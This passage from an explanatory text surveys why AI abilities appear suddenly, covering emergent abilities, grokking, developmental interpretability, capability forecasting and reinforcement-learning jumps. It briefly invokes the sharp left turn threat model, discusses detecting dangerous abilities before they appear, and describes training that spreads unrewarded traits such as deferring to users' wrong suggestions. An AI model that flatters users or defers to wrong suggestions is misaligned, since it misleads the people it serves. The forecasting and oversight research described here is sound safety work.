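Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. For the string task, Baherwani and colleagues compared the 16 most important heads for one prompt with those for another in seven of the 410-million-weight models. Of all the heads in the two sets, an average of 22.9 per cent were in both, compared with 4.8 per cent by chance. In one model the overlap was 6.7 per cent, close to chance. Even the simple ability to repeat a string seems to depend on several partly overlapping circuits that develop separately.

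According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, van der Wal and colleagues found in 2025 that abilities generally appear at similar stages of training whatever the random seed, though a few runs differ substantially. Averaging over many prompts could make the timing look regular even if it is erratic for each prompt, which may explain the apparent conflict in the evidence.

### What makes attention hard to learn

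Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they did know it. One was a version of the parity problem with 16 inputs and 16 outputs. When each output depended on eight inputs, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bias that pushed attention toward the right inputs, the network learned the task in under 1,000 steps. The plateau came almost entirely from having to learn which inputs to attend to, since the arithmetic afterwards was easy.

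In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Longer rows led to longer plateaus, although the rule was no harder. With 512 cells per row, no network without the bias toward the right cells made progress in 10,000 steps. With the bias, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. Sudden improvements may therefore be most likely when inputs are long and only a few places in them are relevant. The experiment tested nothing close to the tasks where this would matter most, such as finding one decisive line in a large program.

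Networks with more attention heads learned faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so networks with more heads have more chances to find it. If they are right, gradient descent steers one network while its heads act somewhat like a pool of candidates. This is only a hypothesis, and the parity experiments by Barak and colleagues count against the idea that learning depends purely on luck.

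Random timing across seeds also doesn't imply that a model finds its answer at a random moment, because the starting weights may largely determine the timing, as in those parity experiments. Baherwani and colleagues did not test this with Pythia. Even if it is true there, a developer could not tell the timing from the starting weights.

All the Pythia models in the study have fewer than a billion weights, and the abilities are elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether complex skills in larger models depend on attention in the same way.

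### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

If skills arrive this abruptly, one might expect the loss to fall in visible jerks, yet apart from the early bump it usually falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. On their quantization hypothesis, a model's knowledge consists of many separate units, or quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. It learns the most useful ones first, and their usefulness follows a power law. The k-th unit helps on a share of examples

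p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. If each unit reduces the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, then the loss that remains after n units is the sum over all the units still missing:

L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^−α

This is a smooth curve, although every term in the sum disappears in one step.

The main experiment uses α = 0.4, which makes the hundredth unit useful about 630 times less often than the first. Learning that unit removes only about 0.05 per cent of the loss that training could remove, too little to notice on the overall curve. If the time needed to learn a unit is proportional to its rarity, doubling the length of training adds about 64 per cent more units but lowers the remaining loss by only 18 per cent.

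Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 parity tasks with these frequencies. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the average loss declined smoothly. In a similar experiment with 64 tasks, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) found in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* that the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median task.

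Individual skills can therefore change sharply while the loss curve stays smooth or nearly flat. Some direct evidence of this also comes from real language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method by Kangaslahti and colleagues that groups training examples whose losses change in similar ways. The groups correspond to concepts that models learned abruptly, with no matching sudden change in the overall loss curve.

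The hypothesis only approximates language. In the Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues examined, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions depend on many units at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the hypothesis usually underestimates how quickly loss falls as training gets longer. It also considers the Domino model, in which a network learns tasks one after another at a steady rate, but doesn't present that as a full description either.

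### Why everything would rarely jump at once

When hundreds of skills jump at unrelated times, overall performance improves gradually. For a model to improve suddenly at everything, many skills would have to depend on the same missing part. Minniti and colleagues built a small example with 32 tasks, each of which combined a part of its own with a part shared with other tasks. The network learned one task's own part first, and its performance on that task stalled at a partial solution. When the network learned the shared part, the loss on that task fell sharply. Any other task that lacked only that shared part would have been completed at the same moment.

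Their theory also gives a reason to expect broadly shared parts to arrive early. The time needed to learn a part is approximately proportional to

κ/p

where p is the share of examples that need the part and κ is its difficulty, given what the network has already learned. Suppose half of all examples need one part and one example in 10,000 needs another. The first part would have to be 5,000 times as difficult to arrive as late as the second. Induction heads fit this pattern, since they are useful almost everywhere and form in the first few per cent of a large run. At that stage, few advanced skills are waiting for them.

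A late jump across many fields is still possible on this account. The difficulty κ changes during training, and some parts become learnable only after others. Minniti and colleagues give the example of computing the eighth power of a number, which is much easier for a network that can already square. A very general method of reasoning might likewise become easy all at once, after a long list of simpler skills has been learned. The formula relies on several approximations, and the researchers tested it on logical puzzles and a transformer that writes numbers as English words, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such a jump is in a large language model. But it does suggest looking for a part that nearly everything needs and that training has so far failed to produce.

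### Watching circuits form

One aim of developmental interpretability is to look for such parts while a model trains. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) describes the field as the study of how a model's internal mechanisms form, compete and stabilize, as embryology does for an organism. He argues that it could let developers prevent a dangerous ability instead of discovering it in the finished model. Prevention requires signals that change before the model's behaviour does.

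Researchers have found some such signals in cases where they knew which circuit mattered. In BERT, the grammatical attention heads appeared before the grammatical ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Zucchet and colleagues found something similar for factual knowledge, where the recall circuits formed during a plateau, before performance improved.

A more general signal is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes the shape of the loss surface around a model's current weights. Consider all nearby weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. Apart from a slowly varying factor, their volume is

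V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

If the surface is an ordinary bowl in two directions, λ is 1, so halving ε halves the area. If one of the two directions is flat, λ is ½, because moving that way doesn't change the loss. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights make no difference, and a rising one suggests that the model now relies on a more exact arrangement of them. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the coefficient and the models' structure and behaviour through training in two settings, and found preliminary evidence that changes in the coefficient coincide with developmental stages.

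Researchers can also estimate the coefficient for one attention head at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Wang and colleagues did this in 2025 with a two-layer transformer. The curves for different types of head gradually separated, and the researchers found a previously unknown circuit for common groups of tokens. Unlike the progress measures for grokking, this method doesn't require anyone to specify the circuit beforehand. But it takes a lot of computation and has so far worked only in toy models. A change in the coefficient doesn't by itself show which ability is coming or whether it is dangerous.

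Researchers found nearly all of this evidence by matching signals to known events after training had finished. Nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition in advance. Ordinary tests of behaviour don't solve this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that testing a model at intermediate checkpoints gives only limited assurance about the finished model, since a little more training can add an ability. In the Pythia results, for example, a test at the last checkpoint before a jump would have found almost no sign of an ability that the model had 1,000 steps later.

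Repeating a training run would help developers estimate how much the timing varies, but for a large model this costs about as much as the original run. It is less expensive to test the model more often during training and to look at the probabilities it assigns as well as its final answers. Neither precaution would detect an ability that nobody thought to test. Researchers have begun to forecast one narrow behaviour, the memorization of particular passages, using smaller models and partly trained versions of the same model.

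## Emergent abilities: jumps between models and how they are measured

Grokking and the formation of induction heads happen within one training run. Much of the debate about sudden AI progress is instead about finished models of different sizes, where a large model can do something a smaller one cannot. These are different phenomena, though people often treat them as the same. Gradient descent never turns the smaller model into the larger one, because each is trained separately from its own random weights. A wide gap between two finished models is therefore consistent with training that moves in small steps, and a smooth trend across models doesn't show that any single run was smooth.

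### Abilities that small models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples from published tests and plotted each model's score as one point against the computation used to train it. On simple arithmetic, GPT-3 and another language model, LaMDA, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at 13 billion weights and LaMDA's at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

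Experts can misinterpret a lack of improvement as models grow. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a later model with the same general design, passed the test with 540 billion weights.

The threshold also depends on factors other than model size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion weights, although GPT-3 and LaMDA were close to chance with more than twice as many. Better training data may explain the difference.

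Abilities may seem to appear suddenly because the models being compared differ greatly in size. PaLM came in three sizes, each about eight times as large as the one before, so an ability that appears between two of them could have developed gradually at sizes in between that nobody trained. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that the performance curve might look smooth with enough intermediate sizes. He considers the flat part of the curve more important, because extending it would not predict the rise. He notes that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, but could not predict some other abilities even from models trained with half as much.

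### How a score can produce a jump

If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all of a 30-token answer right with probability q^30.

| Chance of each token being right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 97% |

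If a test gave credit only for perfect answers, the model's score would jump from 4 to 74 per cent as q rose from 0.90 to 0.99, while its average number of wrong tokens per answer would fall from three to less than one. A short test exaggerates the jump. At q = 0.80 the model produces a perfect answer about once in 800 attempts, so on 100 questions it would probably score zero and seem to lack the ability.

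This is the argument of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They assume for illustration that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of weights N, as (N/c)^α with α negative. The chance of a perfect L-token answer is then about

exp(−(N/c)^α)^L

which rises steeply when L is large. In the four-factor model, the multiplication took place among the weights and slowed learning itself. Here it takes place in the scoring, so nothing in the network has to change abruptly.

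Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92 per cent appeared under just two scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. They also created a jump in an image classifier by counting it as successful only if it labelled every image in a group correctly.

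They conclude that some reported emergent abilities are probably artifacts, but not that language models cannot have any. Their paper cites the sharp left turn threat model as one reason the question matters. In an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer went further and suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The experiments don't support that much reassurance, because a model whose loss per token improves smoothly can still unexpectedly become able to complete a task.

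### When only complete success counts

Wei replies that for many tasks people want an exact match. The answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a series of correct steps, and people may not know how to divide a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. A developer could then predict the next model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

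This reply matters more for the sharp left turn than whether emergence is "real". If a dangerous project needs 30 correct steps, a model whose accuracy on each step improves smoothly from 90 to 99 per cent goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. The artifact is harmless only if nothing important depends on complete success. But each jump is specific to one task, and unrelated tasks would rarely jump at once.

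Some jumps also remain under scores that give partial credit. Wei points to a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss curve itself bends sharply at a certain model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. This threshold is clearly real, but it only separates one model from another, because gradient descent cannot add a layer during a run.

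Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, gave this kind of reason when he told Quanta Magazine (*How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*) that the mirage argument was "not the full story". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### The same size with different luck

Both sides usually compare one model of each size, so their comparisons can't show how much ability varies among models of the same size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured this variation by training many models that differed only in their random seeds. In their main experiment, they trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

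At many sizes, some networks solved most of the longer sums and the rest solved few or none. The share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually with network size. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. Anyone who trained only one network of each size would probably get something close to the most common result, and so might report a threshold.

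Suppose the chance of success is 30, 45, 60 and 75 per cent at four increasing model sizes. If many researchers each trained one model of each size, about 43 per cent of them would see a single clean switch from failure to success, even though the chance of success rises by only 15 percentage points from one size to the next. Those researchers would disagree about the size at which the switch happened.

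Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the odds themselves, when highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. They interpret three layers as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs did not succeed until networks were well above that size.

The researchers also gave each network a continuous score by averaging its loss on the worst token of every answer. The two groups remained, so strict scoring didn't create them. In a separate counting task, average performance fell as networks got wider over part of the range. This decline came entirely from a lower chance of success, since the successful networks kept improving.

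Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it with a version of the open model Qwen2.5 that has half a billion weights. They randomized its final attention layer and output layer, then retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero. At 10 per cent, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 per cent, the score for guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large did so consistently at only 10 per cent.

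The split remained when the researchers measured loss on the exam instead of accuracy. But the distribution of training loss across the models had a single peak, so the usual measure of a run's progress did not show that the models fell into different groups.

This experiment also explains how learning a narrow skill can look like broad progress. The two groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. MMLU uses such questions to test subjects from mathematics to law, so a model without that skill scores badly in every subject, whatever it knows. When it acquires the skill, its scores can rise across the exam although it has learned nothing new about any subject. Zhao and colleagues think the same skill drives the jumps seen on MMLU in ordinary language models.

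In a third test, models turned statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, but the training examples also fitted a simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent because they applied neither rule consistently. Networks with six layers were more consistent. Most of the 80 followed the right rule perfectly, while some followed the wrong one and scored zero.

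These results weaken part of each side's case. A better scoring method won't always remove the jump, since a model can firmly have or lack a particular rule. But an ability may be possible in models smaller than the first one seen to succeed. The results are also difficult for the local-steering view, because gradient descent moved every network in small steps, yet networks of the same size ended up in two distinct groups with few in between. However, Zhao and colleagues compared the networks only after training, so they don't show whether the successful ones acquired the ability slowly or suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues showed in Pythia that it can arrive suddenly, and at a different time for each seed.

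### Selection among finished runs

A developer who trains several models and keeps the best one is performing selection in Demski's sense. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a 20 per cent chance of gaining the ability (p = 0.2), the chance that at least one of ten runs gains it is 89 per cent. The developer would then probably release a model with an ability that four out of five such runs lack. Each candidate reached its final weights through small steps, but choosing a successful run over a failed one gains the full difference in ability between the two groups at once. Selection gains much less when results form a single bell curve, because the best of ten runs is on average only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

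Keeping the best checkpoint from a single run is also selection, but all the candidates lie on one path, so the developer can only recover a state that training has already passed through.

Repeating a frontier training run is very expensive, so developers have more room to choose among recipes tested on small models than among full runs. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 25 collections of training text for a model with a billion weights by training models with 4 to 90 million weights on each collection. This took roughly 10,000 times less computation than testing the collections at full size. A developer can then train one large model on the top-ranked collection.

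### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If a test shows only guessing, its scores contain almost no information about when improvement will begin. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get more. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on examples of a particular task, and it makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more examples, the ability appears in weaker models still. Snell and colleagues describe the shift by

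E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which the ability begins to appear, and k, α and C are constants that they fit to the data. They then extend the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gives a prediction for a model without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and compared its predictions with the versions that have 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true loss. They could successfully predict the results of models trained with about four times as much computation on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, but only about twice as much on tests of common sense and grammar. Since each leading model tends to use several times more computation than the one before, this gives at best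 about one generation's notice. They also predicted that the LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion weights, but no model of that size existed to test the prediction.

In their data, checkpoints from models of different sizes had similar scores at the same pretraining loss, so a partly trained large model resembled a smaller one trained for longer. This suggests that an ability that separates two sizes of model should also appear during the larger model's training. The formula they fitted to the scores is flat up to a certain loss, then rises at a constant rate as loss falls further. Their method predicts where that rise begins without assuming a leap. Emergence on MMLU and the common-sense test remained when they measured probabilities instead of accuracy.

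A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial steps in an expert's solution. Patel and colleagues used such early signs to extrapolate accuracy from early checkpoints over an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the error of existing methods. They also note an earlier finding that only a minority of attempts to extrapolate performance on specific tasks are reliable.

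Forecasts within a run can be more precise if researchers know the mechanism. An induction head needs an earlier head that records the previous token, and Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the earlier head to predict the induction head. In 30 small transformers with different seeds, the earlier head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the time until the ability appeared. The best warning based on training loss came only 50 steps ahead. Howe fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on ten new runs of a wider network, and the ability appeared within the predicted interval every time.

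Howe also tried to make the rule fail, using an artificial language where recording the previous token was useful for another reason. The first head formed in all ten networks that were unable to develop the ability, so the rule gave a false alarm for each one. Also requiring an early sign of copying behaviour removed the false alarms. The method therefore depends on knowing what the first head is for and which ability should follow it. Snell and colleagues need less knowledge of the mechanism, but they still need a test and training examples for the ability.

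### What trends across released models can show

Recent models have improved very quickly. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, finds a clear acceleration on several measures that seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that the acceleration may be weaker on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

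Scores on a single benchmark can rise more abruptly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, and leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent.

A steady trend in horizons can produce a leap in a benchmark score. If every task in a benchmark takes people between two and eight hours, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months moves from the easiest tasks to the hardest in about seven months, so the score would climb from low to high within a year. Rapid growth in horizons can itself come from modest gains in reliability. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right has the same chance of completing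 693. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

Neither trend shows what happened during any one training run. Developers change the model's size, data, training methods and tools between releases, and they choose which models to release. Horizons could rise smoothly even if runs were full of abrupt changes, provided these happened at different times for different tasks, and scores on one benchmark could leap even if every ability grew gradually within each run. Part of a leap may also come from the test set-up rather than from training. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard one. Researchers would need to test closely spaced checkpoints from the same run to find out whether an ability arrived suddenly during training.

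## Reinforcement learning: long failure, then sudden success

Reinforcement learning produces some of the clearest jumps within a single training run. Developers use it after pretraining, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts the problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An all-or-nothing score can make gradual improvement look sudden when people compare finished models. In reinforcement learning, such a score also determines what the model learns from, so it can make the improvement itself sudden.

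### A small selection and a small step

One update of a typical method has four stages:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. A program scores each answer, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The method compares each score with the average for the same problem.
4. A gradient step changes the weights to make above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable.

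The widely used method GRPO (group relative policy optimization) works this way. The "policy" is the model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer.

Each update contains both processes that Demski distinguished. It selects among a small pool of scored answers by making the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. But the method then discards the answers and carries only one set of weights, slightly changed, into the next update.

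Reinforcement learning also draws only on what the model itself writes, so the model can learn from a correct answer only if it happens to produce one. In pretraining, the text supplies the right next token even if the model gave it a very low probability.

### Why rare success delays learning

Suppose a model solves one kind of problem with probability p, and training directly adjusts the log-odds of success, z = ln(p/(1−p)). The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1−p). Following the expected gradient gives

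dz/dt = p(1−p)  and  dp/dt = p²(1−p)²

While the probability of success, p, is small, it grows at a rate of about p². One factor of p appears because training seldom has a success to reinforce. The other appears because a given change in the log-odds barely changes a small probability.

From p = 0.001, the model takes about 1,000 units of time to reach 0.1, then about 27 more to reach 0.9, which is less than 3 per cent of the total. If it started at 0.0001, it would take ten times as long to reach 0.1, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would take the same time.

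Ordinary supervised training on the right answer would nearly remove the plateau. It gives dp/dt = p(1−p)², so p rises from 0.001 to 0.1 in about 5 units of time and to 0.9 in another 13. The plateau is therefore long because the model has to find the answer itself.

In the product-of-factors model, the weights changed less abruptly than the ability did. Here the single adjustable quantity, z, also speeds up sharply. It rises by 4.7 over the 1,000 time units of the wait and by 4.4 over the 27 time units of the rise. Every step is still small, because z never changes faster than a quarter of a unit per unit of time.

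Real training relies on sampled answers, so the length of the delay depends partly on chance. At p = 0.001, only about 6 per cent of 64-answer batches contain a success. In the rest, every answer scores zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing about what works. GRPO normally also divides each score difference by the spread of scores within the group, which makes a lone success among 16 answers count nearly four times as much. This shortens the plateau, but when successes are this rare, its length is still inversely proportional to the starting success rate.

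### Grokking without memorization

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) shows curves of this shape for language models trained on problems they had never solved. One set of problems came from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. In the HAS family of problems, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

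The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion weights. It solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. It was then trained with GRPO on 742 similar problems, with a reward only for programs that passed every test case. This training made no progress because there were no successes to reinforce.

Sun and colleagues then gave the model partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. It improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one complete solution in 10,000 attempts. After they switched back to the strict reward, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. The model made roughly 345,000 attempts during those 450 steps, at 768 per step.

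They call this grokking, but unlike the network that memorized its addition table, this model failed nearly all its training problems until the jump.

The same pattern appeared on REGEX, a second family of *Manufactoria* problems. It also appeared when the researchers trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, on HAS. In the REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the problems. The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so their curves don't show how much the timing of a jump varies between seeds.

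Two changes made the jump happen earlier. One was to save successful answers and add up to three of them to the pool when the same problem came up again. The other was to show the model which test cases its program had failed and let it continue. With saved answers, however, the model took longer to reach full success once it had begun to improve. Feedback made training less stable, often because the model repeated its original wrong solution.

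Practice on certain other problems could replace the warm-up. The researchers first trained the model on basic families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, which are about equally difficult. Training on REGEX, which like HAS requires programs to recognize patterns in a tape, led to near-complete mastery of HAS. The model trained on COMPR, which requires programs to read the colours as binary numbers, never got far on HAS. On PREPEND, a harder family where the program must add colours to the front of a tape, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit.

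These results support the narrower claim that gradient descent needs a direction to follow. The model did not solve the task when the strict reward gave it none. But once the warm-up had brought solutions within reach, performance rose suddenly, even though the training steps were small.

### How far the new skill transferred

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on the task of writing programs that predict where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. The training problems covered six complications, each on its own, including gravity, a rotating container and several balls at once. The model could already solve a few of these problems, so it needed no warm-up. Around step 200, its success rate on the training mixture jumped from near zero to about 70 per cent.

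| Test problems after training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | below 10% |
| Two complications combined | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths | near zero |

The result for combined complications is the most surprising, because the model had practised the complications only separately and had almost never solved combinations of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easy to combine because their parts are modular. All six complications also depend on handling collisions correctly, so a single improvement could have helped with all of them. The improvement is much broader than learning an addition table, but every task is still a ball bouncing in a polygon. The jump did not extend to problems that required a different approach,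 and generalizing to such problems is what matters most for the sharp left turn.

### When easy problems prepare the way

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers usually train on problems of many difficulties at once. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gaps between those difficulties can determine whether a model improves smoothly or in jumps. In the paper's simplified task, a network starts from one of d possible states and applies a list of L instructions in order. It receives a reward only if the final state is right.

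The network can already carry out any single instruction, and it has to learn to find the right one at each step. Long and short lists both need this skill, but they provide useful feedback at different times. Errors compound as they did in the 30-token answers, so with 90 per cent reliability per step the network would complete a 5-step list 59 per cent of the time but a 45-step list less than 1 per cent of the time. If q is roughly the reliability of a step, the learning signal from lists of length L is proportional to

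q^L (1 − q)

The first factor is tiny for long lists until q is high, and the second shrinks as the network masters the short ones. If the next length is only moderately longer, its signal grows before the signal from the shorter lists has faded. If it is much longer, learning becomes very slow after the first signal fades and before the next one grows.

In the theorem, each length is R times the previous one, and every length is equally common in training. The plateau runs from 99 per cent success at one length to 1 per cent success at the next. Let M be the greatest length, η the learning rate, and C a constant that describes how decisively the network carries out a single instruction. When R grows without limit as d does, the plateau lasts, apart from slowly varying factors, about

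(M/η) d^(C−1)

updates. When R is a fixed number, it lasts at most about

(M/η) d^(C − 1 − C²/(C+R))

If C were 6, for example, the exponent of d would be 5 for large gaps, at most 2 for R = 6, and at most ½ for R = 2. In both cases, the rise from 1 to 99 per cent takes at most about (M/η) times the new length, which is short compared with the plateau between widely separated lengths.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The network has one attention layer, and the part that executes instructions is already accurate and stays frozen. Training follows the exact expected gradient, so it never misses a rare success through unlucky sampling. Almost no wrong sequence of instructions leads to the right state, and problems differ only in length. The result also describes the limit of very large d. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in practice may need rare skills or planning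 that easy ones don't.

Their experiments support the smooth case better than the predicted jump. A small network trained on lists of 5, 15 and 45 steps progressed from each length to the next, but one trained on 5 and 35 steps never succeeded at 35. They then trained language models to multiply numbers. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved steadily when the training problems included every size from three to nine digits. When they included only three, six and nine digits, it stalled for a long time after learning the easiest problems and never solved the hardest. A run that ends on a plateau doesn't show whether a jump would have come later.

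### New procedures or old ones made reliable

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only sharpens those it already had. If it only sharpens them, the skill was present before the jump, and someone could have found it by sampling enough of the model's answers. A sudden rise in reliability would then be less mysterious than the sudden appearance of a new way of solving problems.

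Sun and colleagues describe the main evidence for sharpening, from Yue and colleagues in 2025. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the originals did as well or better when both had many attempts. For example, suppose an original model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained version always solves 80 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original would solve about 92 per cent of them, while the trained version would still solve 80 per cent. The blog post *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* also tends to support sharpening, arguing that such training changes a model's propensities.

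By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer training expanded what a model could do on puzzles where the original performed poorly. The HAS result is stronger because the language was new and the original model had failed all 12,800 attempts. Those failures are still compatible with an average success rate of up to about 0.02 per cent.

The published answers from before and after training suggest that the distinction isn't sharp. In one failed answer, the original model already planned to use a finite state machine, a standard way to track how much of a sequence has matched. But its program rejected the tape at the first colour that didn't fit. After training, the model wrote a program that returned to an earlier state and kept reading. In this example, the general idea was latent, and training added the ability to carry it out correctly in an unfamiliar language.

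Sharpening can also make new combinations possible. If two independent skills each work 1 per cent of the time, a task that needs both succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Raising each to 90 per cent makes the task succeed 81 per cent of the time. Neither skill is new, but the model can now do something it almost never did before, and later training can build on it. The theorem on mixed difficulties works this way, because each individual step is available from the start.

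Huang and colleagues cite a controlled study by Zhang and colleagues that helps reconcile the two sides. It found genuine gains mainly when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do. Both outcomes therefore seem possible, and a sudden rise in success doesn't by itself show which occurred.

### Traits that spread along with success

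Updates also spread features of the answers that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as agreement with the user, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. For a trait that is visible in the text, the change in its average level T is

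ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if the answers that gain probability tend to show the trait. The reward need not mention the trait at all.

The equation follows from the definitions and holds for any update that changes the probabilities of answers, so it doesn't explain why an update favours particular answers. It does show that one gradient step on the weights is also exactly a round of selection among possible answers.

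Soubki and colleagues tested whether they could use samples to track such changes in a model with half a billion weights. They gave the model arithmetic questions with a suggested answer that was sometimes wrong, and rewarded it only for being correct. Their estimates closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong suggestions influenced the model. In a smaller simulation, traits correlated with good answers became more common, and a trait could not spread if it appeared in none of the answers.

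A sudden rise in the success rate can make a trait spread suddenly too. Suppose a trait appears in 70 per cent of successful answers and 40 per cent of failures. If the success rate rises from 1 to 90 per cent and those shares stay the same, the trait's overall frequency rises from about 40 to 67 per cent. Chance may also matter more after a long plateau, because the first few successes can share features that have nothing to do with why they worked.

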